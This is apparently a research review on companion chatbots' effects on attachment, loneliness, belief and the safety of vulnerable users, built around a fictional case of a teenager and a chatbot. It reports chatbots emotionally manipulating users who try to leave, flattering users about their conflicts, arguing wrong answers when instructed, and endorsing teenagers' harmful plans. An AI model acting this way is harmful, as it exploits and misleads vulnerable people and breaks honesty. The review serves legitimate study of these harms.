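| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
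| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, connectedness) | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A warmer style produced more attachment, but over four weeks that attachment did people no measurable good or harm. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, their sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this combination as "wanting" without "liking", a distinction from addiction research.

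The effect was strongest at a setting of about 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28. This is a concern for developers who train on people's immediate approval, because relationship-seeking chatbots are most attractive in a first conversation.

When the trial ended, however, participants who had used the relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely than the others to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, an option that 44% of all participants took. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference either. The trial therefore gives little support to Shi and colleagues' proposal that regulators limit memory in emotionally supportive conversations.

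Kirk and colleagues also tested the effect of topic, as well as style, by having some participants discuss emotional and personal matters and others British politics. The emotional conversations led to more reliance on the chatbot, and after a month those participants had slightly worse emotional health than the ones who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics slightly improved emotional health and talking about feelings had no effect. This inference is less certain because participants were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation group.

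### Messages that keep users from leaving

De Freitas and colleagues audited five major companion platforms to see how the chatbots responded when a user tried to end the conversation. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reports that all five used emotional manipulation. One chatbot answered a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described its character grabbing the user's wrist to stop them from leaving.

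The researchers also tested such messages on a sample of the general population and found that they significantly increased engagement. De Freitas suggests that they work because a user who leaves both gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon somebody in need. The review predicts that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to look after, as may adolescents, whose social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. The experiment did not test either prediction.

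A person might stay longer out of curiosity or to complain, so staying longer doesn't by itself show dependence. The audit also doesn't establish that anyone at these companies wrote the messages, since a brief persona instruction can be enough for a model to produce them. But De Freitas notes that most of these apps make money from engagement, which gives an operator little reason to look for the problem.

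This finding is more useful for judging responsibility than a general finding about warmth. The message appears after the user has tried to leave, so an operator can hardly claim the user asked for it. The operator could also remove it without changing the rest of the companion, including whatever makes it comforting.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Several experiments show that this comfort can be real. In the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and three co-authors, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. The effect depended on the chatbot's instructions, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. An unhelpful chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did.

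Simulated empathy therefore contributed to the relief, and an operator that removed it to prevent attachment would also remove much of that relief. When the researchers had people repeat the conversations daily for a week, the relief returned each day but did not build up.

A trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

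De Freitas objects that the students in the human group had met their partners briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, though that seems more like an advantage of knowing a person than a flaw in the comparison. The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an hour or so without changing how lonely someone is overall.

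In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

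In the study's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that a trial of that size could detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations, which few of the people affected would notice. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. That would fit the slight disadvantage of emotional topics in Kirk's trial. But writing about one's troubles in a diary every evening might have the same effect, and the French trial had no group that did so.

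Even practical use of chatbots may replace some human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. More than four in five participants used AI assistants mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 on a standardised scale. The two-week group also spent more time with other people and met more of them in person, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. Participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have gone out more because they expected to.

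Some chatbots are designed for a specific emotional problem rather than open-ended companionship. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. The session produced a sustained fall in distress, but the control group only filled in questionnaires, so some of the benefit may have come from spending time thinking about the breakup.

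In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, students with a wellness app did slightly better on loneliness and belonging than the comparison group. The effects were only 0.03 and 0.04 on a standardised scale, although students used the app more often than the trial required. The benefits for depression that Bengio and colleagues describe also come from chatbots built for mental health care. An operator cannot assume that a romantic companion chatbot will have the same benefits, and a distressed teenager may not know the difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

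### Older people and people with dementia

There is little trial evidence on older people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such a pilot can show that older people will accept the product, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra attention participants receive. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot cannot replace the richness of human relationships "but it's not nothing".

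The larger trials provide limited evidence about older people. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British census, so it included older adults, but only those able to complete about twenty online sessions. Older participants were also less likely to have used AI for company before the trial. The odds of having done so fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 75-year-old had less than half the odds of a 35-year-old. In the Replika trial, half of the participants were 32 or younger.

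Randomised trials of conversational companions for people with dementia are even rarer. Researchers have run trials in care homes with robotic pets such as PARO, a furry seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked. But PARO does not talk, so it cannot agree with a resident's false belief that a nurse is stealing from them, or promise a visit from a husband who has died.

A useful trial would need to compare the chatbot with an alternative a care home could offer, such as a weekly visitor, and have carers report what residents may not remember. It would also need to keep checking, as the illness progresses, whether residents understand that they are talking to a program. Until such trials exist, an operator that markets a companion chatbot to people with dementia is relying on evidence from people who do not have the condition.

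### Harm that averages can hide

Most of these trials report an average over a broad group of adults. Suppose that after a month with a chatbot, 95% of users are better off by 0.05 standard deviations and 5% are worse off by 0.95. The average change is zero, so the trial reports no effect, even though one user in twenty is considerably worse off. An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people, such as housebound users with nobody else to talk to.

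Kirk and colleagues tracked each participant separately and found that 23% became sadder at parting from the chatbot over the month while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern doesn't establish that someone is dependent, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

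Guingrich and Graziano compared the more vulnerable Replika users, such as those with more loneliness and mental health problems, with the rest. The vulnerable users did not report a larger effect on their social lives, but there were only 31 of them. If a serious harm affected one such person in twenty, a group of 31 would include no cases about a fifth of the time.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would probably include no cases, but an app with ten million users would have about a thousand. Researchers also have to protect their participants, and Kirk and colleagues monitored theirs throughout. No ethics committee would let a team assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that agrees with them, so trials can reveal least about the people at greatest risk.

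The trials also involve far less use than the cases that end in court. The minimum in the Replika trial was ten minutes a day for 21 days, or three and a half hours in total. Jonas, who spent his nights talking to Wren, could have passed that total by the end of his first weekend.

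## Experiments on belief, trust and judgement

Jonas ran because he believed his classmates were after him. Experiments on attachment make it plausible that he trusted Wren, but not that Wren's replies changed his beliefs. To test that, researchers have to measure people's beliefs.

### How to measure a change of mind

In a full experiment, researchers ask people what they believe and how sure they are, have a randomly chosen group talk to the chatbot, and ask everyone again. They compare that group with a control group, and ask again weeks later to see whether any change lasted. Suppose people who discuss a rumour with a chatbot go from 40% to 60% sure that it is true, while a control group that discusses holiday plans goes from 40% to 45%, perhaps because being asked made them think about it. The chatbot's effect is then 15 points, not 20. Each of the main experiments below leaves out at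 least one of these steps, and none of those on adults tested whether the change lasted.

Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or intends by communicating with them. It is not harmful in itself, and it can be open, well reasoned and useful. An error is a false statement that nobody intended the chatbot to make. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness.

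The same reply can be an error or manipulation, depending on why the chatbot gave it. If Wren's model endorsed the plot only because that fitted the conversation so far, it made an error, though the error may still have persuaded Jonas. If the operator had designed Wren to isolate users so that they would stay longer, the same reply would be manipulation, and the operator would be more to blame.

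### Flattery about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The readers had decided against the writer of every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The researchers tested these models in 2025, so the rate may not hold for current ones.

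They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four such posts and read a single reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving somebody out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

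Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table compares people who received the sycophantic replies with those who received the critical ones.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" reply (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
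| Having been in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was the participant's own, probably because people already have settled views about their own quarrels. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

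Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and placed more trust in the model that wrote them. They were also 13% more willing to use it again in the two experiments where this was reported as a percentage. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as decent, and that flattery lets them do so without changing anything. Many participants also mistook the flattery for a fair verdict, describing the sycophantic model as objective or honest about as often as others described the critical model that way.

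Neutral, machine-like replies and warm ones did not differ detectably in how much they influenced people's judgements. People who thought an AI had written a reply rated it lower than people who thought a human had, but there was no detectable difference in how much it influenced them. An operator that makes a chatbot less warm and clearly labels it as AI might therefore not make its flattery any less persuasive.

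The comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the difference is due to flattery alone. There was no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical version criticised every participant, so those who had done nothing wrong were better off with the flattering version.

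The same problem affects the finding about preference. People liked a model that approved of them more than one that was required to condemn them, which doesn't establish that they would prefer flattery to a fair assessment. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on trust and a stated willingness to return, which is much weaker than the emotional dependence that worries clinicians.

These experiments demonstrate persuasion. They also involved mild manipulation, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's verdict in advance and told participants only at the end. When a commercial chatbot agrees with users in this way, the cause is usually its training rather than an instruction to mislead, so the agreement is closer to error than to manipulation. A company that knows about the effect and keeps it because users come back would be harder to excuse.

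### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop listening to a chatbot that keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were. For example, they had to decide whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI "advisor" for up to five minutes each.

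The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In one group it argued for the correct answer to each of the first four questions, and in another it argued for the wrong answer each time. On the fifth question it always opposed the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

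| Participants, all students | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of a correct answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of a correct answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% (difference not significant) |

Some people would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer. Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time by chance, compared with 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident. By this estimate, chance explains much of the 61% in the first row but little of the 48% in the last row.

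Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. People rejected some of the wrong advisor's claims but did not become more wary of the advisor itself. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, the always-wrong advisor won them over in only 53% of the earlier conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 83% for the always-right one.

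Feedback helped people discount a bad advisor, but it also made them more likely to be misled when a good one was wrong. Once the advisor had given four answers that were confirmed as correct, it talked two thirds of participants out of a correct answer of their own, although participants had been 95% sure of these answers on average. Chatbots are often right about homework and recipes, so a user may have good reason to trust one by the time it says something false about their health or their family. Outside a laboratory, users may never be told the right answer. For example, nobody was going to give Jonas the right answer about his classmates after each conversation with Wren.

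In a further experiment, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. But the human advisors were a poor substitute for a parent or a doctor, because they were other volunteers who often knew little about the question and wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

The AI advisor was also more likely to succeed if its first message flattered the participant. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed careful thinking were slightly harder.

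The researchers had told the advisor to give wrong answers, so participants faced deliberate deception, a form of manipulation, but they could not tell that it was deliberate. Those who had received feedback from the always-wrong advisor knew that it was unreliable, but they rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and an instruction to mislead (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations. This weakens the argument that a user should have noticed that a chatbot was working against them.

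All participants had also read a warning that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. With no unwarned group for comparison, the warning may have reduced the effect somewhat, but it did not prevent it. An operator that relies on a similar line under its chat window should not expect much from it. This persuasive power can also do good. Jones and colleagues note that other researchers have used conversations with a model to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories.

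### Older adults and moral counterarguments

Most of the people this advisor misled were students of about 21. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83, all in Japan. Participants judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, in one version by pulling a switch and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments against their answer, read the arguments aloud and judged again.

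In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older adults and 23% of the students reversed their judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 41% and 32%. Across both dilemmas, the age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The older adults moved significantly further than the students along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma. The researchers also analysed all the characteristics together to see which predicted a reversal.

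| Characteristic | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Older age group | More reversals | No clear link |
| Lower cognitive function | No clear link | More reversals |
| Lower confidence in the first answer | More reversals | Not quite significant |
| Finding the decision difficult | More reversals | More reversals |
| Trust in AI | No clear link | No clear link |
| Earlier use of such chatbots | No clear link | No clear link |

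In the footbridge dilemma, people who scored 10 points lower on an IQ test had nearly twice the odds of changing their minds. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people use the chatbot's reasoning to save mental effort, much as they might use a written reminder. That could help someone make a difficult decision, but it could also leave them open to a bad argument.

The lack of any link with trust in AI fits the other experiments. Cheng's participants thought less of replies labelled as AI but followed them anyway. Jones's students gave the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% still switched to its answer. In one of Cheng's experiments, flattery did have more effect on people with a positive attitude to AI. But a carer who asks an older relative whether they trust chatbots will probably learn little about how easily a chatbot could sway them.

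The effect of age is hard to isolate because about 84% of the students had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before, compared with 12% of the older adults. Novelty may therefore explain part of the difference. No group judged the dilemmas twice without hearing an argument in between, and none heard the same argument from a person. Some participants may therefore have reversed their judgements because they thought again, or because the argument was good, regardless of who made it.

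The reversals were not mistakes, since the dilemmas have no agreed answer. The arguments were open and participants knew that they came from ChatGPT, so this was persuasion without manipulation. It would be unfair to treat an older person's willingness to reconsider as a symptom.

### Children and unreliable machines

Researchers often use made-up words to study young children's trust. A child watches someone name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, then hears the same person give an unfamiliar object a made-up name. The child's trust is selective if they adopt the new name only from a speaker who was right before. With human speakers, children do this reliably from about the age of four, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*.

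Young children also consider accuracy when deciding whether to trust a machine. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 with either a robot or an adult. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. Older children treated an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate adult alike, while younger children trusted the inaccurate adult more. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human, and the children generally preferred whichever had been accurate. When both had been accurate, the children leaned towards the robot. PsyPost reports that this preference was stronger in the younger children, and that older children increasingly favoured the human.

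*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) compared 168 children aged 4 to 7 with 168 adults in a word-guessing game. A human or robot partner suggested the right answer four times and then the wrong answer four times, and players found out after each guess whether it was right. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children and the adults did, and they became more sceptical after the errors.

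However, the older children went on trusting the robot for longer when it apologised for its mistakes. An apology from the human partner did not have this effect. Chatbots apologise readily, but an apology does not make the next answer more accurate. In another version, the partner said it had given the wrong word on purpose. Trust then fell fastest, and the children often rejected its help altogether. But real manipulation is seldom admitted, so this result is little evidence of whether a child would detect it.

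The radio station 2SER describes a study led by Anna-Lisa Vollmer at Bielefeld University in which children gave in to pressure from robots that were clearly wrong. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children accepted ChatGPT's wrong solution to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. It notes that children are more likely to trust such systems too much on unfamiliar subjects.

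In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), young people built their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design justified, while the trust of those aged 14 to 18 matched design quality more closely. The two groups worked in different settings and had different lessons, so age may not explain the difference.

The young and the old are therefore not always easier to persuade than others, although this is commonly assumed. Schoolchildren who could see a partner's mistakes were harder to mislead than adults, and students without feedback followed a bad advisor almost nine times in ten when they were unsure of the answer. People were easier to persuade when they were unsure and had no way to check. Children still need more protection than most adults, because they know less and will more often be in that position.

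### Short conversations with healthy volunteers

All these encounters were brief. Conversations in Jones's first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Cheng's participants received $4 for a 20-minute session. The stakes were also low. Participants lost nothing if they were wrong about a billiard ball, and Cheng's team chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. People may change their minds about physics more easily than about their friends, but months of nightly conversation may have effects that one short session does not.

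Jones and Tamura also tested chatbots that contradict the user, whereas a delusional spiral depends on agreement. Jones's results on agreement do not fit the Bayesian model well. In one experiment, confident participants tended to become slightly less sure of their answer when the advisor agreed with it. However, they had started out nearly certain, so their confidence had little room to rise. Cheng's findings are closer to Jonas's situation, but believing one was right in a quarrel is still very different from believing in a plot.

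These experiments included almost no people with dementia or psychosis. Nobody in Tamura's study reported a history of dementia or psychiatric illness, and the older group's average IQ was 116, compared with a norm of 100. Cheng and Jones recruited online volunteers and students. If one person in a hundred in Cheng's live experiment had a psychotic illness, that would be eight people, or about four for each version of the chatbot. The results support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery, but do not show whether people with a psychotic illness are more susceptible than others.

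In Jones's experiments, people became warier only when they learned that the advisor had been wrong. Someone with dementia may forget that a chatbot misled them, and someone with a fixed delusion may see the correction as part of a plot against them. Both are plausible, but none of these experiments tested them.

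## Safety tests with simulated vulnerable users

In a simulated-user test, researchers or software play a vulnerable person, such as a suicidal teenager, and score the chatbot's replies. Researchers can send the same messages to a dozen chatbots and compare them without putting anyone at risk. Such a test could reveal how a chatbot tends to reply to a vulnerable user, but not what a real person would do after reading the reply.

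### How a test works

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested how 15 models responded to a simulated male user who was gradually losing touch with reality. Most such tests follow the same five steps as this study.

1. Write the persona. The man was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and grew suspicious of technology. A clinical psychologist checked the script.
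2. Run the conversation. Every model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. A fixed script makes the comparison fair, but the user cannot react to the replies. In other tests a person or a second language model improvises the user's part, which is more natural but gives each chatbot a different conversation.
3. Define a safe reply. The researchers looked at whether the model recognised signs of illness, how confident it was and what it advised.
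4. Score the replies. Four trained psychology students rated them all. Many teams use a language model as the judge instead, which is faster. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, cite evidence that such judges overrate replies and miss failures that experts notice.
5. Check that the judges agree. If they don't, the scores say more about the judges than about the chatbot.

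Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two judges each mark 90% of replies as safe at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, judges who agreed on 91% of replies would have a kappa of only 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

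Sterna's four judges agreed poorly on whether a model had told the user to end the conversation and get professional help (0.17 on a similar scale). Some counted any advice to see a professional, and others only advice to stop using the chatbot. The team split the question in two and judged the flagged replies again. Two coders then agreed on 95.3% of a sample when asked whether the model had advised the user to limit or stop using chatbots (kappa 0.90).

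### Fictional teenagers and harmful plans

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including general-purpose chatbots, companions, role-playing characters and therapy apps. The teenagers were a depressed girl of 15 who had withdrawn from everyone, a boy of 16 in a manic episode, and a boy of 14 in trouble with the law. Each asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas. Clark pressed for a clear answer and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

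Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, although the paper's tables add up to 20. Nine of the ten chatbots supported the girl's plan to spend a month in her room talking only to AI friends. Four supported the manic boy's plan to leave school, and three supported the younger boy going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. None approved of trying cocaine. All ten responded firmly to explicit talk of suicide, but three endorsed a veiled reference to it, apparently without understanding what the girl meant.

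The two companion chatbots had the highest endorsement rate, at seven or eight out of 12, compared with 12 out of 48 for the other eight chatbots. The companion chatbots and the two role-playing characters required users to confirm that they were adults, but continued the conversation when the user later gave a much younger age. Jonas also gave a false age when he joined. If he later told Wren his real age, his parents could argue that the operator had the information it needed to act.

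In this small pilot study, Clark chose the chatbots for convenience and played every teenager. Clark also praised the chatbots for being helpful, which may have made them more agreeable. A teenager who wants approval might praise a chatbot too, but the 32% figure is not an estimate of how often real teenagers receive such support.

Another limit of Clark's scoring is that a chatbot could pass by rejecting every plan and ending the conversation. Many child-safety tests count a refusal as safe. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with young people, and showed them chatbots' replies to invented messages from children in trouble. Several considered refusal itself harmful. A child who already believes that nobody will help may take a refusal as confirmation and stop asking.

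The practitioners wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, keep replies short and put the most important point first. They also wanted chatbots to admit their limits and direct the child to a trusted adult or a specific service. Even a correct referral can fail. In one invented message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner pointed out that this child would not call a sexual assault helpline, because the name implies violence.

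The practitioners disagreed about some replies. One approved of advice to talk to the child's mother, but another thought it could be very dangerous in the circumstances. Recommending a nearby clinic is more useful than giving a national number, but it requires the child's location. Some practitioners wanted chatbots only to connect children with people, while others thought some support was better than none. A chatbot trained to satisfy one of them might therefore fail a test designed by another.

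### Risks for older users

A question about how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark is fairly harmless from most people, but an older person with poor mobility who tries it could have a serious fall. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around 50 such risk types, which cover mental well-being, money, medicine, manipulation and abuse, and privacy. The researchers drew these from incident reports, a forum about elder care and earlier studies, and kept only those that affect older people disproportionately.

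A safe reply must acknowledge the risk to an older person, avoid enabling the harm, and offer a safer alternative, such as waiting for someone to help with the light. In May 2026 the researchers reported results from sending the same 500 risky messages to each of ten models. Two language models judged the replies and agreed on 82% of them, and the researchers settled the rest. When 60 members of the public judged a sample, their majority votes matched the test's labels well (κ = 0.81 for replies).

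| Model | Safe replies | Replies that failed both criteria | Messages the model itself flagged as unsafe | Safe replies with an added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 3.0% | 79.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.4% | 5.4% | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 13.6% | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 15.4% | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 43.8% | 15.0% | 62.2% | 91.6% |
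| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 17.2% | 61.0% | 91.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.2% | 19.0% | 42.2% | 90.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 17.8% | 63.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 28.2% | 8.4% | 72.0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The rates also make many of the replies look more dangerous than they were, because most of those counted as unsafe met one of the two criteria. For example, a reply that advised waiting for help with the light but never mentioned the risk to an older person would count as unsafe.

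The finding that a model can identify a message as unsafe and still give an unsafe reply will probably matter for longer than the rankings. When Fan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only to classify the messages, it flagged 95.2% as unsafe, yet 55% of its replies to them were unsafe. It must therefore have given unsafe replies to at least half of all the messages even though it could identify them as unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini had a different problem, because it flagged only 8.4% of the messages.

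The researchers then added a safeguard, a separate model that checked each message for the 50 risks and, if it found one, gave the chatbot hidden instructions on how to respond. GPT-5.1's rate of safe replies rose from 56.2% to 91.7% without retraining. The gain would probably be smaller in real use, because the safeguard checked for the same risks the researchers had used to write the test.

The rates also don't measure excessive caution. All 500 messages were risky by the researchers' definition, so a chatbot that warned every older user about everything could score very well. A message counted as risky if the writer was recognisably old and mentioned no precautions, even if nothing suggested that they were frail. Fan and colleagues advise developers to treat age as one cue among several and to avoid patronising language. For users who seem cognitively impaired, their policy tells the chatbot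 to take extra care with financial, medical and legal decisions, but not to test the person's memory or confront them about what is real.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots in a suicidal crisis

Fan's test used single messages, but a crisis usually develops over a conversation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) divide suicidal crises into five stages, from no sign of risk to an attempt. In a comparison published in October 2026, they tested two of these stages, suicidal thoughts and active planning, because the response a person needs changes most sharply between them.

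A language model played six people, among them a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. It held ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots for every combination of person and stage, 960 in all. A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, replacing professional care and drawing the user away from other people. The table shows the share of conversations with five or more flags.

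| Chatbot | Type | Conversations with at least five flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

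The companion chatbots did much worse than most of the general-purpose ones, but Grok's result means that product type alone does not determine how safe a chatbot is. When the user moved from thoughts to planning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini became safer, while Grok and the companions became more harmful. Age also made a difference. In conversations with the widow at the planning stage, the companions averaged 29.2 flags and the general-purpose chatbots 7.7. With the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, the averages were 10.6 and 4.2.

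Recognising the crisis again did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations, but about the same share had five or more flags. The companions often listened without judging, which might reassure a parent who glanced at the conversation, but they seldom referred the user to crisis services.

Liao and colleagues tested the public versions of the chatbots, so their results reflect any instructions the operators had added. Their scoring is less certain, because six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations, and one reply could receive several flags. Users also create Character.AI's characters, and those written as bullies can be expected to behave that way. But the operator hosts the characters, and the one presented as a therapist had the highest rate of harmful behaviour.

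### Warning signs scattered through a conversation

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether chatbots notice when someone mentions their troubles in passing. Their simulated user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as making a meal from what is in the kitchen, and gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, for example by apologising for being slow after sleeping badly. In one version all five hints appear in the 21st message, and in the other they are spread across the conversation.

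Three community mental health workers helped write the nine scenarios. Two of them independently decided how strong a response each scenario needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard in the other three. In November 2026 the researchers reported the results of more than 7,400 conversations.

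| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested at least some support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 rarely met the standard here, although it had recognised the crisis in almost all of Liao's conversations, where the user spoke of suicide. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the hints were spread out. Peart and her co-authors suggest that developers concentrate on open statements of crisis because a reply to one is easier to write into a policy, test and defend. The crisis protocols in California and New York law also focus on open statements.

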